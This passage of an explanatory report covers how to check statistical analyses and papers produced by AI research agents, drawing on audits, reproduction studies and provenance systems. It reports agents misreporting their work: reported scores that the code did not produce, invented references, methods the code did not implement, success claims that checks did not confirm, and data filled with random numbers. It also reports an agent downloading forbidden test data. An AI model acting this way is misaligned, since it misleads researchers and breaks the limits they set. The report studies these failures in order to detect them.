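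Twenty specifications applied to one dataset are not independent, because they all use the same patients. If the treated group happens to contain healthier people, most of the specifications will make the drug look good. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore lower. The following figures assume two-sided tests whose results follow a normal distribution, with the same correlation between every pair:

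| Correlation between the tests | Chance of at least one significant result | Average number of significant results when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 16% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |

When tests are closely correlated, a false positive is less likely to occur at all but more convincing when it does. If there is no real effect, one test in 20 is still significant on average, but the significant results tend to occur together. A researcher who finds that six specifications agree may take this as strong confirmation, even when one unlucky division of the patients produced all six.

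An analyst can inflate the false-positive rate even if she runs only one test. This happens when she chooses the test based on how the data look, because she would have chosen a different test if the data had looked different. Statisticians call this problem the garden of forking paths.

An agent makes analysis faster and cheaper. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, an agent took about 15 minutes and $1.68 to fit 100 specifications and write a report.

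### Fixing the analysis in advance

A researcher can prevent much of this by registering her analysis, which means depositing a dated plan before she sees the results. The plan names the rows, variables, model and test. If she follows it, she runs one main test and its false-positive rate stays at 5%. She can still explore the data afterwards, as long as she labels those results exploratory.

When an agent does the analysis, the preregistered plan should also name the model, the prompt, the number of runs and the rule for choosing or combining them. Otherwise a researcher could register one specification and still repeat the run until she liked the answer. Registration is weak protection when the data already exist, because an agent can try hundreds of specifications before anyone deposits a plan. It is safer to withhold part of the data from the agent, as with test labels, and to test the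 chosen specification on that part once.

A registered plan can still contain a poor choice, and the code may depart from it, as the agent's code did in the eye study.

Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their exact prompts along with code and data. Their strongest confirmation-seeking prompt included an instruction not to mention the exercise in the agent's report, which publishing the prompt would expose. Researchers should also state how many runs they started and keep all the traces, because publishing a neutral prompt would not reveal that a researcher had discarded 19 runs with it.

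### Reporting every defensible result

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, runs all the sensible combinations and reports every result. A specification curve is a common way to display the results. The top of the chart shows the estimates from lowest to highest, usually with their confidence intervals. Below each estimate, a column of marks shows which options produced it. If most of the lowest estimates share one option, that option probably lowers the estimate. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* lists older, related methods in economics, hydrology and climate science.

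Miao and colleagues built such a curve from 4,392 specifications of the immigration question that had passed review. The estimated effect was negative in 71% of them. Results tended to be negative when specifications used the number of immigrants living in a country and positive when they used new arrivals. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so a reader who saw only one report would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

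They also propose an m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the alternatives:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of specifications with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

If 100 of the 4,392 specifications give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 2 × 100/4,392, or about 0.05. Among the human analyses of the immigration data, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if researchers had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' collection. Miao and colleagues interpret the excess as a sign of selective reporting, but it could also arise because human experts and AI agents prefer different methods.

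Gao and Xiao applied multiverse analysis to ten published papers, for $28 to $96 each. One agent listed the analysis options, and another rated their validity before anyone had seen an estimate, because someone who already knows the results can remove inconvenient specifications by calling them invalid. In one paper on a policy change, all 216 specifications gave a positive effect, though it was typically about half the published size. In another paper, only 22% of specifications gave an effect in the published direction, and none of those was statistically significant.

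Because the tests are correlated, the 216 positive estimates are not independent confirmations. Gao and Xiao therefore recalculated the whole curve for 172 false dates on which the policy had not changed. Few of these curves were as strongly positive as the real one (p = 0.035). However, they had moved the false dates further from the real one after a code review found the original choice flawed, and the result was not significant with the original dates. Another model rejected the test altogether.

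A multiverse analysis thus involves debatable choices of its own. For one of the ten papers, no specification remained significant under the main assessment's test, but 38% did when another AI model repeated the assessment with a different test. The two assessments reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers.

### What if all the analysts share a bias?

Cheap agents make it easy to search for a convenient result, but they also make multiverse analysis practical. In one reassuring example, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the published specification of one human team from the red-card study and let them fill in the details the team had not reported. The new estimates clustered around the original, so the missing details hardly affected the result.

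Repeating an analysis with many agents shows how much the result depends on the choices that the agents vary. As the eye study showed, it can't reveal an error that they all make. Suppose each agent's estimate is the true value plus a shared bias and a random deviation of its own. Averaging 100 estimates makes the typical random deviation ten times smaller but leaves the shared bias unchanged, so the average looks very precise but may still be wrong.

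Suppose 98 of 100 agents analysing the gene X experiment count the 24 samples as independent, and two correctly count only the six dishes as independent. The curve of p-values is almost flat at 0.003, with two outliers at 0.18. The two correct analyses get an m-value of 0.04 and look suspicious, while the wrong ones look typical. A reviewer who recognised the mistake would exclude the 98, but an AI reviewer might make the same mistake.

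Agents share preferences. In the study by Gao and Xiao, all 150 agents estimated yearly change by fitting a trend line, and none used the method of relative changes that 58% of human teams had chosen for similar questions. The wording of the task may have encouraged this. Preferences can also differ between models. When 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents analysed trading volume, 34 counted shares. The spread of the Codex estimates was only 1.7% per year, compared with 10.7% for the Claude agents. Most Claude agents had counted dollars, so a majority vote among them would have favoured rising volume. Counting shares, as almost all the Codex agents did, had shown a fall.

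Agents that read each other's work can also come to agree without better evidence. After seeing the five top-rated reports, 87% of the Claude agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao attribute much of the convergence at this stage to imitation.

The share of estimates on a specification curve that support a conclusion is not the probability that the conclusion is true. For immigration, the fact that 71% of estimates were negative partly reflects how often the agents tried each measure. In one of the ten published papers, 91 of 192 specifications supported the published effect. But 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" on outcomes measured before the supposed cause occurred, so nearly all the support probably came from an existing difference between the groups. Testing for an effect on earlier outcomes is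 a form of negative control.

A researcher whose analyses disagree should therefore start by stating which quantity she wants, since that alone may settle a disagreement like the one over trading volume. She can then exclude specifications that don't fit the study's design, for reasons she would accept whatever results those specifications gave, and run negative controls on the rest. If the remaining analyses still give opposite results, she can't answer her question with these data, and she should report the range of results and the choices that change them. If they agree, she still needs someone who knows the field to look for an assumption they all share, and ideally new data collected in a different way.

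## Does code that runs prove the claim?

An assistant that analyses data can hand over its code along with its conclusions, so a researcher can run the analysis herself. If the program finishes and prints the number in the report, the result looks confirmed. But whether she should believe the claim depends on four separate questions:

1. Does the code run?
2. Does re-execution return the reported number?
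3. Does the code do what the text describes?
4. Does that method support the conclusion?

### A false claim with a reproducible number

Suppose an assistant has blood tests from 100 patients who took a drug, half of whom responded to it. It reports, "We trained a model on all 100 patients. It classified them with an accuracy of 0.93, so doctors can use it to predict which new patients will respond."

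In fact, the blood tests have nothing to do with the response. The model is flexible enough to memorise the test results of 86 patients together with their outcomes. The other 14 have no results on file, so the model can't tell them apart and predicts the same outcome for all of them, which is right for seven. The accuracy is therefore

(86 + 7) / 100 = 0.93

The code runs without errors and involves no random choices, so it returns 0.93 every time. The text also describes the code accurately. But the conclusion is false because the program scored the model on its own training data, a form of data leakage. The model has memorised the blood results in that data. A new patient's results won't match them, so the model's prediction will be right only about half the time.

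If the assistant had written that it tested the model on "patients held out of training", someone could catch the problem by comparing the text with the code. In the original version the two agree, so the researcher has to know that accuracy on training data doesn't measure how well a model generalises.

She could train the model on 80 of the patients and score it only on the other 20. It would then get about 10 right. One small test isn't conclusive, though, because a model that guesses gets at least 14 out of 20 right about 6% of the time.

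Each question needs different evidence:

| Question | What the researcher needs | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code run? | Code, data, software versions and any models the code calls | A helper file is missing |
| Does the number come back? | Random seeds and a tolerance for normal variation | The report quotes the score of another version of the program |
| Does the code do what the text describes? | The text and the code side by side | The text describes an elaborate search, but the code applies a simple rule |
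| Does the method support the conclusion? | Knowledge of the field, and often new data | The program scores a model on its training data |

A missing file doesn't make a claim false. It only means that nobody can check the claim by running the code.

### When nobody knows the right answer

In software engineering, a test oracle is a means of determining whether a program's output is correct. A program that sorts names is easy to test because anyone can see whether the list is in order. In research, the right answer is often unknown because the purpose of the analysis is to find it, a difficulty known as the test oracle problem. In the drug example, nobody knew beforehand how accurate the model should be, so 0.93 raised no suspicion.

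Some research problems come with an oracle. Ding and colleagues give the example of FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs and an evaluator runs and scores each one. FunSearch produced new results in mathematics.

A published reference value can also serve as an oracle, but it may be wrong. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist in Hangzhou, used an AI model to predict boiling points. The predictions repeatedly differed from the values in a widely used reference database. Pios assumed the model was wrong until he checked the original literature and found that the errors were in the database.

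Metamorphic testing can check code without a known answer. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then compares the two outputs. The planted effect in the gene X experiment was a test of this kind, because it should have doubled the reported ratio.

Changing the units is another such test. Suppose a program fits a line to patients' weights and blood pressures and finds that pressure rises by 0.50 units per kilogram. The researcher converts the weights to pounds and runs the program again. A kilogram is 2.2046 pounds, so the slope should now be 0.50/2.2046 = 0.227 per pound, and the p-value should stay the same. But suppose the code deletes any weight above 150 as a typing error, a limit meant for kilograms. After the conversion, the program deletes everyone heavier than 68 kg, and the results will usually change by more than the conversion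 can explain.

A change of units can also expose a method that depends on an arbitrary choice. A nearest-neighbour model predicts that a new patient will have the same outcome as the most similar patient in its training data. Suppose the new patient is 50 years old and weighs 70 kg. One earlier patient was 52 and weighed 70 kg, and a second was 50 and weighed 71.5 kg. Measured in years and kilograms, they differ from the new patient by 2 and 1.5, so the model predicts the second patient's outcome. If weight is in pounds, the differences are 2 and 3.3, so it predicts the first patient's outcome. If those outcomes differed, changing the unit changes the prediction.

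The researcher can also shuffle the rows and run the program again. In most datasets the order means nothing, so the results should stay the same apart from rounding. Suppose a program reads blood tests from one file and outcomes from another, and pairs them by position instead of by patient number. This works only while both files are in the same order. If she shuffles the rows of one file, the results will change because the program now pairs blood tests with the wrong patients' outcomes. The test needs more care when the order is part of the data, as in a series of daily measurements, or when the program makes random choices. In the second case the results vary a little anyway, so she has to compare the change with the normal variation between runs.

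The program that returned 0.93 would pass both tests but fail the shuffled-label test, because the model would memorise the shuffled outcomes and score above 0.9 instead of about 0.5. Metamorphic tests catch only violations of relationships that someone thought to test, so a program that consistently analyses the wrong outcome could pass all three.

### An audit of 75 AI-written papers

The Chain-of-Evidence Integrity Audit applies checks of this kind to papers written by AI systems. In *ScientistOne* (2026), a paper from Google Cloud AI Research, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues used it to compare their system of the same name with four open-source systems. Each system wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer engineering, such as finding cheaper routes for data between cloud data centres. All five systems used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every problem came with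 an official program that scores solutions, so the auditors could check the reported scores against it.

The audit consists of four checks:

- Score verification: the auditors run the submitted code on the official scoring program and compare the result with the score in the paper.
- Specification violation: language models inspect the code for broken task rules, such as answers written directly into the program.
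- Reference verification: software looks up every reference in four academic databases, and a language model examines the near matches.
- Method-code alignment: language models read the paper's method section next to the code and judge whether the paper describes a fundamentally different algorithm.

Scores can vary between runs, so Meng and colleagues ran each scoring program five times. They accepted a reported score if its relative difference from the re-run score was within

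max(1%, 3σ/|s̄|)

where s̄ is the average score and σ its standard deviation. If the average is 100 and the standard deviation 0.5, the tolerance is 1.5%, so a reported score of 101.4 passes and one of 102 fails. The check left out one of the five problems because its score depends partly on the speed of the hardware. That left 12 papers per system.

| System | Scores verified | Papers that broke task rules | Invented references | Papers whose method matched the code |
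|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Across the four other systems, 42% to 92% of papers passed score verification, and 20% to 80% had code that matched the method. The systems invented up to 21% of their references. No single check would have caught all the problems. DeepScientist reported almost all its scores correctly but invented a fifth of its references, while AI Scientist v2 invented no references but got most of its scores wrong.

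### Why the scores and methods did not match

AI Scientist v2 runs its experiments in stages, and in four of its seven failures the paper reported a score from a different stage than the submitted code. One paper reported 25.39, from a test in which the system had removed one component, but the submitted program scored 22.79. Meng and colleagues call these mismatches cherry-picking, although one of the four reported scores was 4.7% too low. DeepScientist's only failure was a paper that treated a cost as a score to maximise, so the solution with the highest cost looked like the best.

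Other mismatches had more ordinary causes. Several of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed when the auditors ran them separately, because they relied on helper files that were missing from the submission. On one problem the system had used a modified copy of the scoring program, and on another the scores varied by 2% to 3% because nobody had fixed the random seed. A failed score check doesn't prove that a system made the number up.

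A score can also be reproducible but invalid. One task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier calculations. AI-Researcher's program moved values between columns within each row, which raised the score but corrupted the table. Rerunning the program can't reveal this, because it gets the same inflated score each time, so someone who knows the purpose of the task has to read the code.

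Method descriptions failed most often in AutoResearchClaw, where the agent that writes the paper never sees how the program works. That agent invents names for algorithms and describes methods from the experiment's records. In one case, the paper described an elaborate search through possible networks, while the code added a penalty to connections it had already used.

ScientistOne's one failure was of the same type. Its paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's own summary of the study, uses the same phrase as an example of what the other systems did.

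The audit does not test whether a paper's conclusions follow from its results. An automated reviewer, which also ran on a Gemini model, accepted only six of ScientistOne's 15 papers, although all 15 had passed the reference and rule checks. Across all the systems, the problems it reported most often were missing comparisons with published methods and the use of indirect measures instead of tests of whole systems. Rejected ScientistOne papers also contained vague claims such as "near-optimal", which ScientistOne's internal checks did not fully catch.

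### How far can the audit be trusted?

Meng and colleagues designed the audit and also built ScientistOne, one of the five systems audited, so they knew in advance what it would have to get right. ScientistOne takes its references from Semantic Scholar, one of the databases that the audit searches, so a perfect result on references is almost guaranteed. The audit also doesn't check whether a real reference supports the sentence that cites it.

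The comparison depends on how well the team adapted the other systems. They had to rewrite AI Scientist v2's goals and change its prompts in 14 places to make it work on these problems. They attribute most of its ten rule violations to a mismatch between its design and the tasks, and advise readers to leave it out of comparisons on rule-breaking and method descriptions. Excluding those figures doesn't change the ranges given above for scores, references and methods, because the highest and lowest figures for methods come from AutoResearchClaw and AI-Researcher.

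Some of ScientistOne's leads are also too small to be strong evidence that it is better. It had no invented references out of 337, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, and AI Scientist v2 had none either. The difference between ScientistOne's 14 of 15 and AI-Researcher's 12 of 15 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.6 by Fisher's exact test), but its lead over AutoResearchClaw's 3 of 15 is much too large to be explained that way. ScientistOne was the only system that did well on every check.

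The checks for rule-breaking and for method descriptions rely on language models' judgement. Meng and colleagues took the majority vote of several models. This removes some random errors but can hide a violation that most judges miss. If each of five independent judges has an 80% chance of spotting a violation, the majority catches it 94% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority catches it only 32% of the time. One DeepScientist program moved values between columns in the same way, but only two of the five judges flagged it, so the audit recorded no violation.

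People checked every problem the audit flagged in scores, rules and references, and a sample of its judgements on methods. Checking the flags removes false alarms but doesn't find problems the models missed.

A separate study suggests that the problems extend beyond Google's audit. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories assessed 135 papers generated by nine AI agents and found integrity defects in 114. Only three agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review.

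### Human-written papers have the same problems

Failure rates for AI-written papers are hard to judge without knowing how often human researchers make the same mistakes. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI pipeline called AuditOwl to compare text and code in 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Code was available for 87 of them. AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 as medium or high severity. Most involved incomplete code or differences between what the paper described and what the code did. AuditOwl could find the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of papers.

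Eleven machine-learning researchers examined 120 of AuditOwl's findings and judged 1.7% wrong and another 8.3% trivial. Its flags therefore seem reliable, although this check doesn't measure how many discrepancies AuditOwl missed. The numbers aren't directly comparable with the Google audit, which counted a method as mismatched only if the paper described a fundamentally different algorithm.

SAI Labs, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, also tried to rerun the experiments in the 168 papers selected for oral presentation at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), about 0.7% of submissions. AI agents extracted each paper's claims, downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments where possible and compared the results with the paper. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports 104 papers with public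 code but 105 completed reproductions, and does not explain the difference.

News accounts disagree about the main result. Inc. Russia reports that, of 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than two in five claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. Qazinform gives the same counts but says the agents reproduced "more than two of those claims" in the 34 papers. Qazinform probably turned a proportion into a count, since Huxiu, like Inc. Russia, gives the threshold as 40% of a paper's claims. Huxiu places the 34 papers among all 105 reproductions instead of the 92. Either way, the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only about a third of the papers.

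According to Huxiu, the median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced. The other claims may still be true, because code failed to run, files were missing and instructions were incomplete. Four papers relied on AI models that were no longer available. When SAI left out experiments that never ran, stopped early or needed more powerful hardware, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. The remaining failures could be due to errors by the agents as well as in the papers.

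Some discrepancies were clear, however. One paper described a method that trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%. Another included a table of scores from a judge model that did not appear in the published code.

Cost limits this kind of checking. SAI estimated that the median cost of fully rerunning one of these papers would be $8,900 at public cloud prices. The estimate was over $100,000 each for 17 papers, and almost $2.2 million for the most expensive.

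Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) was a much larger effort that summer, with smaller budgets. It invited volunteers to point their coding agents at conference papers and offered the first 750 who applied $20 each in computing credit. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. According to an automated judge, 51% of the papers had at least one verified claim, 23% had at least one claim that was false or contested, and 266 (12%) were fully reproduced. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, so one failed attempt is weak evidence against a claim. Many tests were also much smaller than the original experiments.

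### A matching number can be luck

An agent may get the published number without having understood the original method. *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a test in which AI agents tried to reproduce astronomical studies. For one study, they ran 12 planned versions of the analysis, which differed in the objects they included, the parts of the sky they left out and a correction to the measured parallaxes. Parallax is the apparent shift of a star against more distant objects, which is larger for nearer stars.

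The 12 versions gave distance estimates from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one matched the published value of about 2.70. The researchers ran all 12 before comparing any of them with that value. If an agent had kept trying until a number matched, it could have stopped at a wrong method that happened to give 2.70.

The correction, 0.02 thousandths of an arcsecond, was in the original paper. The agents had read it but didn't recognise how much it mattered until they saw its effect on the results. The distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by the parallax in thousandths of an arcsecond, so a measured parallax of 0.10 gives 10 kiloparsecs, and the corrected value of 0.12 gives 8.3. Another 13 studies in the test came from *Nature*, and in 11 of them the researchers found ambiguities in the method or its interpretation that left the steps of the analysis undetermined.

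### What do reproduction benchmarks measure?

Some benchmarks test whether an AI agent can reproduce a paper's results, and they differ in how much material they give the agent. CORE-Bench, introduced in AI as Normal Technology's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, supplies the original code, so it mainly tests whether an agent can get the code running and find the results. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is harder because the agent has to write the code itself. It divides the reproduction of 20 ICML papers from 2024 into 8,316 separately graded tasks.

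When PaperBench launched in April 2025, the best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Researchers with doctoral-level training did better on a subset of the papers. The agents of 2026 run on much stronger models, so that score is a poor guide to their performance. The grading is also imperfect. A human expert can need tens of hours to grade one attempt, so PaperBench uses a language model judge, whose F1 against human grades was 0.83.

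In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026), a coding agent turned a paper's claims into targets and recorded evidence for each one. Software then checked that evidence, instead of accepting the agent's statement that it had finished. According to a summary of the study, *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agent matched all 158 recorded targets in 12 runs on four papers. But repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets, and some came closer to the published numbers than others. Because the agent drew up its own targets, matching all of them doesn't show that it covered every important claim. The study also tested only four papers, compared with 2,226 in the Hugging Face project, where agents and volunteers fully reproduced only 12%.

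All these tests start from a claim that someone else has already made. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes how the CORE-Bench team tested whether agents can reach sound conclusions of their own. The team gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, whose answers were not online. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars for models and computing, and the researchers who wrote the two papers reviewed the results.

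The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, set up the software, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers without help. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. They objected to weak experimental design and unsupported conclusions, which re-running the code would not have revealed. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But AI review tools had already raised many of the same objections while the agents were working. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments.

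## How can a claim be traced back to its data and code?

Provenance is the recorded path from a claim back to the data, code and sources that produced it. When AI Scientist v2 reported a score from one experiment and submitted the code of another, the auditors had to search its files to find where the score came from. They could have looked this up in a provenance record. Such records are older than language models. Ding and colleagues point out that the Robot Scientist programme, which automated experiments on yeast genes two decades ago, logged its hypotheses and their provenance in a form that software could read.

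### The chain behind one number

Suppose the assistant's report on gene X contains the sentence "Expression was 2.1 times as high in treated cells." A complete chain for that number has five records:

| Record | Content | Link to the next record |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "2.1 times as high" | Names the table and the row for gene X |
| Table cell | 2.1 | Names the line of the results file that it rounds |
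| Output file | 2.0994, saved by run 14 | The log of run 14 names the script and its version |
| Script version | Version 6, with a list of the software it needs | The log also gives the data file and its checksum |
| Data version | The spreadsheet as it stood on 3 March | None; the chain ends here |

A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single measurement almost certainly changes the checksum, so it identifies which version of the spreadsheet the script read. A file name can't do this, because the lab may correct the spreadsheet and save it under the same name.

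The five records are of little use without the links between them. A folder can hold the right script and the right results file even if that script didn't produce the file. The software should therefore write the log while the script runs, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's later account.

The lab can also follow the chain forward, from data to claims. If it discovers that someone swapped the labels of two dishes, it can list every output file, table and sentence that depends on the faulty spreadsheet. After the spreadsheet is corrected, any sentence whose chain still leads to the old checksum is out of date. The notebook that Kosmos cites for a statement is one link in such a chain.

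### What evidence does each claim need?

A number needs a different chain from a reference or a description of a method. The Chain-of-Evidence standard, which Meng and colleagues propose alongside ScientistOne, distinguishes four types of claim:

| Type | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | "Harlow and Chen tested magnesium tablets in older adults" | The work exists in a scholarly database, and its content fits the description |
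| Numerical | "Expression was 2.1 times as high" | A recorded output, such as a line in a log, a measurement or a simulation result |
| Methodological | "We ran a t-test on the dish averages" | The code that does this |
| Conclusion | "The drug affects gene X more than gene Y" | Other supported claims, and reasoning from them that someone can check |

Meng and colleagues compare the standard to ACID, a set of four properties that a reliable database transaction must have. The standard doesn't prescribe how to build the assistant, just as ACID doesn't prescribe how to build the database. The standard applies equally to papers by human researchers. The four types don't cover everything in a paper. For example, they leave out qualitative observations and theoretical properties because these are harder to check automatically.

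Conclusions are the hardest of the four to trace. A reader can recalculate "5% better than the old method" from two numbers, but checking the conclusion that a drug affects gene X also requires knowing how the lab ran the experiment.

### How ScientistOne attaches evidence before it writes

ScientistOne collects its evidence in two stages. It starts from two to four papers, follows their references through a scholarly database and reads up to 100 papers in full. It then runs experiments and saves the scores, the logs and the results of ablations, which are tests with one component removed. The writing stage has six steps:

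1. Conceive: a language model drafts the argument of the paper and gives every factual claim a tag. The tag points to a log line, a score file, a reference or an ablation.
2. Ground: ordinary software checks the tags by fixed rules. Every file that a tag names must exist, and the reported score must match the score of the best run. Scores of rival methods must come from the literature notes or carry the label "estimated".
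3. Critic: a language model looks for problems that fixed rules miss, such as contradictions, exaggerated claims and unfair comparisons.
4. Resolve: a model rewrites the draft and drops or softens whatever lacks support. Ground, Critic and Resolve run for up to two rounds. If too few claims have support after that, the system stops without producing a paper.
5. Compose: models write the paper one section at a time and tag the numbers and references again.
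6. Claim Verifier: a last check compares each claim in the finished text with its evidence, because rephrasing and rounding can introduce new errors. A model then corrects or removes the sentences that fail.

The Claim Verifier uses a different rule for each type of claim. A number passes if it is within 5% of a number on the tagged log line or on the three lines before and after it. For a reference, a language model judges whether the cited paper's abstract supports the sentence. A method description passes if its wording overlaps enough with the tagged part of the log.

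All these rules leave gaps. If the logged value is 2.0994, a reported value of 2.2 passes. If the averages of the treated and untreated dishes are on neighbouring lines, a sentence that swaps them could pass. An abstract often omits the detail that a citation relies on. The rule for methods is weaker than the standard, which requires the code, because the verifier compares the sentence with a log that the agent wrote. This may be how the "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" got into the one ScientistOne paper whose method did not match its code. Conclusions have no rule and are checked only by the critic, and Meng and colleagues list them among the open problems.

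The verifier extracted 639 numerical claims from ScientistOne's 15 papers and matched 627 of them (98.1%) to the log. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as the memory size of a graphics chip that the verifier counted as a result. Meng and colleagues found at most two to four real mismatches. This is a good result for copying numbers correctly, but a high rate is expected because the same verifier also flags sentences for correction during writing. None of the other systems in the comparison keeps the records needed to calculate this rate.

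ScientistOne deletes the tags from the final paper, so a reader who has only the paper can't trace a claim back to its data and code. Anyone who publishes such a paper should release the tagged draft and the logs with it.

### Checks that an agent can't skip

Telling an agent to report only real results is not enough. *EviBound* (2025), which describes a framework for tying an agent's claims to evidence, reports on an agent governed only by its prompt. The agent claimed success on eight tasks, and verification confirmed none of them. The test was small, but the result suggests that the agent should not control the check.

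OmniScientist, an assistant that works directly with images, sound recordings, tables and other raw data, has a check of this kind. As Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) explain in *OmniScientist*, ordinary code decides whether the agent may leave the experiment stage. It compares the agent's result with an execution record, which contains everything the agent's programs printed, the data they read, the figures they drew and the tests they ran. The code rejects the result in any of these cases:

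- No program ran successfully.
- A reported number does not appear in the printed output.
- A figure does not match the record.
- No program loaded the requested dataset.
- The main finding is not among the analyses that the results support.

The code also corrects p-values for the number of tests in the record, including those the agent dropped. One simple method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual significance limit of 0.05 by the number of tests. A p-value of 0.003 is significant if the agent reports two tests, which makes the limit 0.025, but not if the record shows 20, which lowers it to 0.0025. Before the paper is final, a second check compares its numbers with the recorded outputs and its claims with the recorded analyses.

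The exit check would stop an agent that made up data without opening the real file. Kuznetsov and colleagues saw similar behavior while developing their climate assistants, when agents filled in missing variables with random numbers after a failed download. But the check, as Li and colleagues describe it, would not catch an agent that loaded the real file and then calculated with something else.

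The tracing of numbers, which Li and colleagues call a mathematical guarantee, guarantees only that a program printed each number. The wrong ratio for gene X, 1.19, would pass, and so would a number that the agent had typed into a print command. Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore inspect the code before it runs and reject results written directly into it.

Readers can't tell from a paper whether its numbers were checked this way. Li and colleagues had language models score OmniScientist's papers, and they note that tracing the numbers does not directly change the text those models read.

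### Returning to an earlier point in the research

A check at the end of an experiment is of limited help if the mistake happened several experiments earlier. DiscoveryAgent keeps a record that lets a scientist go back. The system works in rounds that each test one hypothesis. In each round, a directing agent gives other agents single tasks, called queries. For every query, the system saves the question, the resulting report and a copy of any code as it stood at the time. A scientist can open any query, rerun its analysis or continue the research from there. This meant that when DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data, which was forbidden, Queen and colleagues had to repeat only the later rounds.

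The same project shows that a complete record can contain bad science. In a study of immune cells, DiscoveryAgent needed to identify paralogs, genes that descend from copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as one family. But biologists give that prefix to molecules on the surface of cells whether or not their genes are related. The mistake undermined the round's conclusion and was found only in a later audit.

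In the same study, DiscoveryAgent reported that "relay genes", which regulate many genes and are regulated by many others, were unusually promising drug targets. Queen and colleagues repeated the analysis and took into account how thoroughly databases describe each gene, since a well-studied gene has more entries of every kind. The association became weaker, and only the link with small-molecule drugs held up. The record made it possible to repeat the analysis, but someone first had to think of this objection, which the original analysis had not accounted for.

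### Wrong claims and missing records

An agent can also change its plan without changing its claims. Suppose it proposes adding a component to an existing model but then replaces the whole model. If the paper credits the new model's score to the added component, the score is real but came from a different model than the one described. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, call this claim drift. They consider a change of plan harmless if the agent updates the description and the conclusion to match.

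The Xcientist system stores the passages each idea is based on and writes a contract for each stage of the work. The contract specifies the inputs, the permitted operations, the files the stage must deliver and the tests those files must pass. One agent does the work, and a separate validator inspects it before the next stage begins.

Wang and colleagues then audited claims from Xcientist and three other systems on three computing tasks. They checked whether the cited source supported the idea, whether the code implemented the idea and whether the experiment supported the conclusion. Each check ended in one of three verdicts: supported, drifted (a confirmed mismatch) or unverifiable, which means that the records were insufficient to decide. With D drifted and U unverifiable claims among N, the audit's drift rate is

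(D + U) / N

The published counts for the three tasks add up as follows. A claim that needs more than one kind of support appears more than once.

| System | Checks | Supported | Drifted | Unverifiable | Drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xcientist | 362 | 333 | 3 | 26 | 8% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 64 | 7 | 51 | 48% |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 54 | 1 | 56 | 51% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 40 | 6 | 65 | 64% |

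The measure's name is misleading because most of the claims it counts have not been shown to drift. Among the claims that the auditors could decide, only one of 55 was a mismatch for EvoScientist and three of 336 for Xcientist. These figures give no reason to think that EvoScientist makes more false claims than Xcientist, but it does leave about half its claims without enough evidence to check. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that unverifiable claims account for most of the difference between the systems. They also built Xcientist to keep the kinds of record they look for in their audit.

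Good records can also show how far the evidence supports a conclusion. On one task, Xcientist designed a memory system for language models that raised the score for correct answers from 0.306 to 0.391 and cut the amount of text per question by 64%. But it had not compared results with and without some of the components, so Wang and colleagues credit the gain to the whole system and not to any one part.

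### Who publishes the records?

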